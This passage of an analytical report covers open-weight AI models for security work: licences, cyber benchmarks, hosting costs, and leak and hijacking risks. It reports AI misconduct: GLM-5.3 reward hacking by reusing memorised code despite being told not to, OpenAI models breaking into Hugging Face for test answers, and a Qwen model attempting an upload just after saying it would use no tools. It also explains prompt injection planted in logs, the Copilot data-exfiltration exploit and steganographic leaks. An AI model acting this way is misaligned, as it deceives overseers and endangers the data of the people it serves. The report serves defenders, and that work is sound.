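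On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

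Lin's position seems better supported by the facts than the appeals court's. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Michael told Anthropic that a deal was "very close" the day after the formal designation. The appeals court's concern still has some merit, because nobody can inspect a large model well enough to rule out sabotage, and a customer who distrusts the developer has a reason to distrust the next version. This applies even more strongly to a new model from a Chinese developer.

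### What an open-weight licence allows

The developer of a downloaded model has no account to close, so its legal hold over the user depends on the licence.

The MIT licence, which covers GLM-5.2, is only a few sentences long. Anyone with a copy of the model may use, change, share and sell it, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The developer offers no warranty and accepts no liability. The licence has no expiry date, limit on users, list of banned purposes or clause letting the developer withdraw permission.

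Z.ai bars military use of its hosted service, but the licence places no such restriction on a defence contractor that downloads GLM-5.2. The contractor may also train another model on GLM's answers, whereas American providers restrict training on answers from their own models.

Z.ai could release its next model under stricter terms or stop publishing weights. Neither would affect the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already have, because the files contain everything needed to run the model and their licence still applies. With an order like the one in June, a government could stop future downloads or make it illegal to use the model, but it couldn't switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Any organisation that depends on a model should keep its own copy of the weights and of the licence in force when it downloaded them, because a public library can remove both.

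Other licences give developers more control. Under Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3, Meta can end the permission of a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. The file would still work, but a company that kept using it would risk a lawsuit. Meta also bans military and espionage uses, though it later made an exception for American agencies and their contractors. DeepSeek's original model licence also bans military use, but the company released its later R1 model under the MIT licence. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how restrictive its licence is.

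Some newer Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate. Alibaba's 2024 licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Meta has a similar rule for Llama, with a threshold of 700 million. Moonshot AI's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large users to display the model's name in their product.

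Few security teams will come near these thresholds, but the cloud companies that serve them might. If a large cloud company fails to agree terms with a Chinese developer, its customers could lose access to the developer's hosted model or never get it. A team running the same weights on its own machines would be unaffected.

### How much can a contract guarantee?

These episodes weaken the case for staying with a hosted model less than it might seem. Only two models went offline in June, for less than three weeks, and customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or another provider the same evening. An organisation that had tested a second model in advance would have lost some quality and perhaps a weekend of work, which is much less expensive than buying and staffing a server room.

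A good contract can also remove many ordinary risks. A customer can ask for a fixed version, a long notice period before retirement, a wind-down period if there is a dispute, and an agreed list of permitted security tasks. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A small company would have less bargaining power than a federal agency.

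However, a contract between a customer and a provider can't bind a government. Legion had a contract and still lost access to Fable. For work that cannot stop, a copy that runs outside the provider's control is better protection than a contract, and closed models can be run this way too. With Claude Gov, a government can run an American model on its own classified systems without letting the developer see its data or shut the model off. This is probably the best option for agencies that can get it, but most hospitals, auditors and water companies can't.

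The public also has an interest in letting providers set limits. When an agency runs an MIT-licensed model on its own machines, no supplier can object to how the agency uses it, and outsiders may never learn about objectionable uses. Hegseth would say this is how it should be, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts. That works as long as the law covers what the agency is doing. Amodei argued that, for surveillance, it doesn't yet. If he's right, a supplier's contract was one of the few limits in place. It was a weak limit, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude, but the dispute over it brought the question into public view.

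## How well do open-weight models do security work, and what do they cost to run?

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers can keep using it whatever a provider or a foreign government decides, but that is only worth paying for if the model does the job well enough. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan tested the leading Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026. Most were several months behind the best closed American models, but usually cheaper to use. There is much less evidence about defensive work, where false alarms and ignored instructions matter as much as skill.

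### How far behind are they?

In July, AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest need only a technical background, while the hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

AISI then paired each open model with a closed one that it matched in performance, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

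AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or just lost track of a long plan.

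Together, the two tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Even when open-weight models lag closed ones by only a short time, they can be much less capable if closed models have just improved a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had ever recorded. CAISI measured the difference in July with all 41 tasks of ExploitBench, the exploit-building test it had also used to study refusals. Each task has 16 goals, ranging from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the goals, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

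Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap a little. In a joint test, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It did not run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows a danger to small, badly protected networks more than to a well-run bank.

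### GLM-5.3 catches up on exploits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights a few weeks later. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, which is further training on particular kinds of task after a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected.

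CAISI's assessment of 17 September found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested it on ExploitBench and published the results on 30 October, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level, control over what the program runs, in 8 of the 41 tasks. Opus 4.8 reached it in one task and GLM-5.2 in none.

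| ExploitBench score | US government tests | Japanese government test | Z.ai's own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 21.0% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% (with AISI) | | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | about 61% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 32.6% | |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | | |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | | |
| Mythos 5 (closed) | | | 78.0% |

Some of the differences between columns come from how the testers ran and scored attempts. For GLM-5.3, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and Z.ai combined the results of three, while the Japanese testers ran each task once. CAISI's 61% is therefore not enough to conclude that GLM-5.3 has overtaken Mythos Preview.

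In the Japanese testers' first run, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, well below its predecessor. When they read the records, they found that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it got no credit for anything it had written in them. They changed three settings, which mainly affected whether their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Grading calls then rose from 19 to 181, and the score rose to 52.1%. A company could easily make the same mistake in a quick trial and reject a capable model.

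ExploitBench tests V8 alone, without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in a real browser. The vulnerabilities it uses are also public, so a model may have seen the fixes or even the exploits in training.

A newer estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch's cyber index. The gap looks shorter on building exploits alone. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted access to it because of this ability. AISI warned in July that its measured lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump, but on this task GLM-5.3 very nearly matched Mythos Preview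 within about five months.

The closed models had improved by then. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's results for ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's models were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the test's 869 tasks within six hours, and Mythos 5 completed 247.

### Most customers can't get the closed models' scores

CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. The joint test of Kimi K3 used the same approach. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on, so these scores are higher than the performance they would see.

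A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a filter blocks a share q of a team's tasks, a blocked task earns nothing, and the blocked tasks are no harder than the others. A model that scores s without filters then scores

effective score = (1 − q) × s

GPT-5.5's 40.7% falls to GLM-5.2's 21.4% when q, the share of a team's work that filters block, is about 0.47. A team would therefore do as well with the open-weight GLM-5.2 if nearly half its work were blocked, but much better with GPT-5.5 if a tenth were. Filters mainly target exploit-building, so q will be high for penetration testers and lower for people who read logs. A trusted-access programme reduces q. For Mythos Preview, q was effectively 1 for anyone outside the vetted group.

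The open-weight scores may be slightly too low. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, although anyone hosting the models themselves can remove them, and AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open models.

### What is known about defence

Finding flaws in source code is the defensive task with the most data, and open-weight models do well at it. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about flaws in real software, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. The gap between the two models is much wider on exploits, but that matters less to a defender who wants to repair software. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the security company Semgrep found GLM-5.2 roughly as good as Claude Mythos at targeted flaw detection, even though Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high in CAISI's exploit test.

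In CyberGym's main test, a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to write an input that triggers it, so a high score doesn't mean that the model can find unknown flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes this point and cites a result from the CyberGym paper, which predates the GLM-5.3 model. When the researchers used models to look for new flaws, they got 759 crashes, but manual checks confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. If an analyst spent twenty minutes on each crash, checking them all would take 253 hours, or about 28 hours per confirmed flaw.

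Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old. That would be impressive, but SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives no false-alarm rate. The findings would be much less useful to a project's volunteers if they had to pick out the real flaws from hundreds of wrong reports.

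The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, also makes a large difference. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared several open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding flaws. The open models did worse on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, which preceded GLM-5.2, matched Opus throughout. A team with a capable engineer may therefore gain more by improving its harness than by waiting for the next model.

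The nearest evidence on patching comes from CAISI's tests of ordinary programming. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model gets a real problem report from a public software project and must write a repair that passes a set of tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, GPT-5.5 81.0% and Opus 4.8 87.1%. The gap was wider on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, GPT-5.5 78.0% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so no model can have practised on its answers. A company's own code is also private, so PortBench is a better guide to how GLM-5.2 would handle it. Neither test checks whether a repair closes a security hole without opening another.

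The government tests didn't cover log analysis. The best evidence on that task is Hugging Face's successful use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. But this is only one case, and Hugging Face didn't publish a count of what the model missed or got wrong.

Sorting alerts is harder than it looks because real attacks are so rare. If b is the share of alerts that are real, r the share of real ones the model catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged alerts that are real is

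precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If a security team receives 10,000 alerts a day and ten are real, a model that catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would pass on nine real alerts and about 200 false ones. That might still greatly help a team that used to read all 10,000, but only about 4% of the flagged alerts would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% would nearly double that share, while catching all ten real alerts would barely change it.

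No published benchmark can give these numbers for a particular company, because they depend on its own systems. The sensible test is to run the model on an old incident whose answer the team already knows. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* similarly argues that GLM-5.2's value depends less on benchmark scores than on whether it improves supervised work.

### Cheating and ignored instructions

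In October, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes worrying behaviour that the company found in separate tests.

In one of them, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Remembering the original makes it much easier to notice a planted change, so the model might do worse on a company's private code, which it has never seen. Nobody had forbidden the use of remembered code, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too.

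The researchers then told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. It still repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule that the task depended on.

Whether an agent obeys restrictions matters more to a defender than a few points on ExploitBench. An investigator may tell an agent not to alter evidence, contact an outside server, or touch a machine that controls a hospital ward. If the agent ignores the instruction and still produces a correct report, anyone who checks only the report will miss the damage. Irregular advises operators to monitor the model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers, and to test how well it obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom.

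Closed models have the same weakness: OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. Irregular's results are therefore a reason for caution with any agent, and don't show that GLM-5.3 is less likely to follow instructions than its American rivals. A self-hoster can at least enforce a rule outside the model, for example by giving the agent a read-only copy of the logs and no internet connection.

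### What it costs

Open-weight models are cheap to use when someone else runs them. At the developers' list prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The equivalent cost was $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it uses many more tokens. The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 needed an average of 11.3 million tokens to reach the first level of an ExploitBench task, more than either of the other models it compared. That still cost less than Opus 4.8, at about $3.70 against $7.26. All 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 with GLM-5.3 and took about 74 hours of running time.

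These are prices for a hosted service, and a security team that needs to keep its data in-house has to provide its own hardware. Most of that cost comes from memory. News reports often list GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, while the files for GLM-5.3, which has the same base, contain 753 billion. The difference of about 1% hardly affects the hardware a buyer needs.

All the parameters have to be in memory, even though the model uses only a small share of them at each step, because it uses different ones for different tokens. With one byte per parameter:

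- The weights take up 753 GB.
- A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, holds 1,128 GB.
- This leaves 375 GB for everything else.

Most of the remaining memory stores intermediate results for each token of text, so that the model does not have to recompute them at every step. Longer logs and additional analysts using the model at the same time both require more of this memory, so the 375 GB limits how much work a team can do at once.

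At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone need about 1,506 GB, which doesn't fit on that server. CAISI used the one-byte version, which seems to be what Z.ai runs for its own customers. To check that the compression did little harm, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, one in science and one in mathematics. Repeating the check on security tasks would be worthwhile. At half a byte per parameter, the weights shrink to about 377 GB and fit on four H200 chips, but the heavier rounding makes errors more likely.

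Rental prices vary a lot between cloud companies and over time, but at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $24 an hour, about $1,150 for a two-day investigation or $17,500 for a full month. The same monthly sum would buy about 380 of AISI's GLM-5.2 runs, or 38 billion tokens, at Z.ai's list price. A team that uses fewer tokens than that in a month pays extra for privacy and control. An occasional user can keep the cost down by renting a server only during an incident, provided that one is available and somebody has already practised installing the model. Staff are a further expense, and for a small organisation they may well cost more than the chips.

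A smaller model needs less hardware but is somewhat less capable. dualuse's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* describes a penetration-testing trial in which the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash worked capably on its own but never reached a full exploit in any scenario. That result is a poor guide to how well the model would summarise a log or sort alerts, which might be easy enough for it. An organisation could reasonably run a small model all the time for routine sorting and rent the hardware for a large one when something serious happens.

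### Attackers have the same models

Criminal groups can also run these models, and may not have to pay for the hardware. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use such models to manage teams of hacking agents, from the first break-in to the spread through a victim's network. Some attackers have already worked this way with hosted Claude, but Anthropic could monitor their accounts, which nobody can do when the model runs privately.

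GLM-5.3's trained refusals offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but their result fits what is known about trained refusals. Z.ai had delayed the release by about two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It also planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to selected partners and verified users at first, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai can enforce those limits on its own service but not on a downloaded copy.

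So far there is little public evidence of serious harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. It's a fair reply to the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and when an attacker runs a model privately, no provider has records linking the model to the attack. We therefore can't tell from the lack of known cases how much attackers are using it.

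It's hard to see how defenders would help by refusing to use these models. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in one month, and a hospital that decides against the model doesn't remove any of those copies. Lawfare, a site about national-security law, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on better security. Closed models can still give defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. But the head start only helps if somebody installs the fixes, and defenders who had no access to Mythos get no private head start.

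A developer has more influence than a defender over what attackers can download, because the developer decides which models to publish and what to train them on. Leaving attack material out of the training data might slow the spread of hacking ability, but it could also make a model worse at recognising attacks. A defender may have good reasons to avoid a Chinese model, such as the risk of a leak or a backdoor, but others can still use it.

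## Can a downloaded model leak data?

The weights of a downloaded model can't send data anywhere on their own, though many people worry that a Chinese model will send their data to China. The weights are a file of numbers, and the arithmetic that uses them to produce an answer doesn't open a network connection. If data does leak, other software has sent it: the program that loaded the file, the server that runs the model, or a tool given to the model.

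How the network is set up therefore matters more than where the model came from. In October 2026, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* challenged the common belief that data "can't leave the building" once a company runs a model on its own servers. Cohere is a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, but it is right about this. A self-hosted model on a machine with open internet access keeps data private only if none of the software around it leaks data.

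### The developer's own app is a different case

The transfers to China that regulators documented in 2025 came from DeepSeek's own app and website. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve security and the user experience, and stopped in April. Italy's regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal because DeepSeek had not shown that Europeans' data would be properly protected in China.

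Security researchers also found careless handling of data. NowSecure reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data without encryption, so anyone intercepting the traffic could read it. Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz contacted the company.

Chinese law gives the state a way to obtain data held in China. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties reach outside China, and the regulators did not show that any intelligence officer had read DeepSeek's data. But DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and would find it hard to refuse a request, and its foreign customers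 would probably never learn of one.

None of this applies to someone who runs the weights elsewhere. War on the Rocks, a national-security site, notes that Chinese developers' apps route data through servers in China, while most users of their open-weight models run them locally. In a November 2026 report, two House committees warned against dependence on Chinese models but conceded that running them in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

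The word "directly" matters in the committees' concession, because a self-hosted model still has several indirect ways to leak.

### Dangers in the download

The oldest problem is the file format. Developers have often saved models in Pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as data. Python runs those commands when it loads the file. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One opened a connection that let an outsider control the victim's computer.

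Hugging Face scans uploads for such files, but the scans miss some. In 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models whose makers had deliberately damaged the files. The scanner failed on the damaged part, while Python ran the malicious commands before reaching it. F5 Labs, the research team of the security company F5, advises users not to treat a library's scan as a guarantee and recommends Safetensors, a format that stores only data.

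Some models also come with their own Python code because standard software doesn't yet support their design. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets an option called "trust remote code". A similar feature for datasets was one of the two ways the intruder got into Hugging Face in July 2026. Leaving the option off is normally enough to block the code, but in late 2025 the developers of vLLM, a popular model server, fixed a flaw that could let remote code run even with the option off.

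A less obvious danger is the chat template, a short script that arranges the user's messages in the format the model learned in training. In 2024, a researcher discovered that the widely used program llama-cpp-python ran these templates without restrictions, so an attacker could use a malicious template to take over the computer. Even without such a flaw, an altered template can add hidden instructions to certain requests, as Pillar Security showed in 2025. The user sees an ordinary conversation, and checking the weights alone would miss the change because the weights are unaltered.

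Users may also download the wrong model. Programs usually fetch a model by the author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register that account name and put a different file at the same address. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks did this in 2025 and got their own code running inside Google's and Microsoft's AI clouds, which still listed the abandoned models. Users can avoid the replacement by specifying the exact version to download, since a new owner can't reproduce the old version's identifier.

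A product's name may not reveal which model it uses, even when there is no fraud. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model without disclosing its origin. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor, was built on one of Moonshot AI's models, and that the public learned this only after an outside developer identified it. Buyers who don't know which model is inside a product can't look up that model's known problems, though the Cursor case is not evidence of a leak.

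### Dangers in the server and in the model's code

The software that serves a model can have security flaws like any other software. In 2025, the security company Oligo found the same serious flaw in servers from Meta, Nvidia and several open-source projects, whose developers had copied code from one another. The servers accepted Pickle data, which can contain executable code, over the network. Anyone who could reach the right port could therefore run commands on the machine, read the prompts and steal the model, whether it was American or Chinese.

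Careless installation alone can cause a leak. In 2025, Cisco's researchers found more than 1,100 servers on the open internet running Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models at home or in a small office. About a fifth of them responded to prompts from strangers.

Some model-serving software also sends data to its developers. By default, vLLM sends anonymous statistics about the hardware and the type of model, but not the prompts. Most companies wouldn't mind, but an intelligence agency might not want outsiders to learn even that it had installed eight new chips and was running GLM. The agency can switch this reporting off.

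Code that the model writes can cause a leak much later. Suppose an analyst asks for a script that collects logs from 50 machines, and the script accepts connections without a password. An intruder can then read the logs, even though the model itself sent nothing. Every model makes mistakes like this. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Whether or not this was intentional, a team should review and test generated code before using it near real data.

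### The Qwen upload attempt

A model with tools can try to send data itself. Cohere found this when it asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting a common attack, in which an intruder downloads a script with a program called curl and runs it. In one run, the model first listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read the network settings. Then, just after writing that it would use no tools, it tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing.

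Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file during a test, but the upload failed because the test machine had no route to the internet. On a developer's laptop, Cohere wrote, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Users had already downloaded the model more than three million times, and Alibaba had not commented by the next day, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

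This is weak evidence of spying. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the string contained neither the list of files nor the network settings. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a normal rule when researchers repeated the prompt. It named suspicious addresses more often in follow-up tests, but only after researchers had written part of its reasoning and commands for it. When Franzen later checked the Beijing address, Alibaba Cloud replied that no such storage folder existed, though it may have existed during the test.

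Several developers thought the model was repeating something from its training, perhaps an address from Alibaba's own test machines. Others suggested it was creating activity to test its rule on, but the rule covered downloads and the model attempted an upload. Cohere accepts that the cause may be innocent. It published no results for other companies' models, so readers can't tell from its post whether Qwen is unusual.

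Even with an innocent cause, the upload would have been harmful if the string had been a password. At the top of Cohere's range, one in 100,000 calls, a team that sends 10,000 alerts a day to a model, at one call each, could see such an attempt about every ten days. Giving the agent no route to the internet is the remedy whether the cause is spying or a training quirk.

### Agent hijacking

An investigator is more likely to run into trouble from an attacker's text than from the model's developer. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means taking over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. It works because the model receives its own instructions and that material as a single stream of tokens. Training teaches the model to follow its instructions and only analyse the material, but no hard boundary separates the two.

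An attacker can hide such instructions in many parts of a log. A web server, for example, records the name that each visitor's browser gives, and an attacker can replace that name with a message to any AI that reads the log. The message might tell the AI to treat a suspicious login as an authorised test, or to send the passwords it finds to a certain address. Attackers can also hide instructions in malware, phishing emails and source code.

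Hosted models have this weakness too. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without the victim clicking anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot read the email along with other files, followed the instructions hidden in the email, and put private data in the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

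Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta": an agent that can read private data, read text from strangers and communicate with the outside world. An agent that analyses a break-in needs the first two abilities, so it is safest to remove its ability to communicate.

How easily a model falls for these attacks still matters, and early Chinese models did badly. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

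Ten months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an office assistant with simulated emails, calendars and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model and picked the best one for each of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. It then tested those attacks on new scenarios, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI also used an automated system that kept revising its attacks to suit each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. As in CAISI's refusal test, only the American models had filters, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the models' training. A self-hoster could narrow the gap by adding filters.

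The adaptive test matters more to a defender, because an attacker who knows that a company uses GLM-5.2 can download the same model and practise on it in private for weeks, then plant the message that worked best in the company's logs. Practising on Claude would mean sending the attacks to Anthropic, which might notice them.

The attacker also gets many tries. If each planted message works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages works is

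P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hostile message had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and there was one in each of 17,000 log entries, roughly the size of Hugging Face's log, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 82%. This assumes the attempts are independent. The true figure would be lower, because copies of a message that fails once will usually fail again. Even so, a very low success rate isn't enough protection for a model that reads a lot of hostile text.

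F5 Labs rates GLM-5.2 less favourably. On its July 2026 index of resistance to common attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, compared with 81.13 for one large Qwen3.5 model and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. But the index also counts jailbreaks, which hardly matter to a defender who hosts a model for trusted staff, so CAISI's result is the better guide here.

F5, which sells security products, also found that a small Qwen model scored 91.04 in long agent tasks but only 58 against the common attacks. Results varied between versions of the same model and from month to month. GLM-5.2's good result against public attacks therefore may not hold for GLM-5.3, or for logs instead of office email.

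### A log-analysis agent on an isolated network

Suppose someone has hacked a hospital's network, and the hospital wants to use GLM-5.2 to read the logs, which contain patients' names and some passwords that still work. The hospital runs the model on a server with no internet connection. Staff copy the logs onto the server, the model searches them and writes a report, and an analyst decides what leaves the server.

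| Measure | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors files, remote code off, chat template read by staff | Commands that run when the model loads | A flaw in the loading software |
| Checksums and a fixed version | Impostor, altered or re-registered models | A model that was harmful when the developer published it |
| No outbound traffic | Telemetry, uploads by the agent, malware calling home | Data that people carry out |
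| Read-only tools | Damage to evidence, changes to other systems | A misleading report |
| Separate credentials | An agent that logs in to other systems with its own access | Working passwords inside the logs |
| Human release of results | Obvious secrets, hidden links, unsafe scripts | Anything the analyst overlooks |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so matching codes show that two files are the same. The comparison is reliable only if the original code comes from a trustworthy source, because someone who breaks into a model library could replace both the file and the checksum beside it. Hugging Face found no evidence that July's intruder had tampered with public models, but the hospital would still be safer getting the checksum from Z.ai's own site or from a partner that downloaded the model earlier.

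To cut off the server, the hospital should block outside requests to the domain name system (DNS) as well as web traffic. Computers use DNS to look up web addresses, and malware can smuggle data out in the names it looks up. The hospital should also update the server software from files that staff have checked, because an isolated machine that nobody updates will accumulate known flaws.

The agent could do most of the work with one tool that searches the logs and another that adds text to a draft, so it doesn't need a general command line. Neither tool can delete a record or contact another machine. Before the analysis starts, the hospital should cancel every password it knows the intruder accessed, so that the most dangerous part of the log is useless to anyone who steals it.

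The analyst's review is the last barrier, but a tired analyst may approve whatever the agent has written. The hospital can reduce the risk by releasing reports as plain text, because an image in a formatted report could leak data when an analyst opens it on a connected laptop, as in the Copilot attack. Any script in the report needs separate testing because it will run outside the isolated network.

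In theory, an attacker could hide a message in the wording of a model's report. A typical 40-character access key holds about 240 bits, so a hijacked model could encode it by choosing between two equally natural words in 240 places. The attacker would then have to obtain the report and know the code. An analyst who writes the summary in her own words destroys the message, even if she didn't suspect there was one.

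These measures don't ensure that the report is correct. A hijacked agent that can't send data out can still omit the intruder's second account, and the hospital may then reopen its network while the intruder still has access. Staff should check important conclusions against the original entries and search for common signs of intrusion without the model. Isolation also can't remove harmful behaviour hidden in the weights, though it limits what that behaviour could do.

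### How this compares with a hosted model

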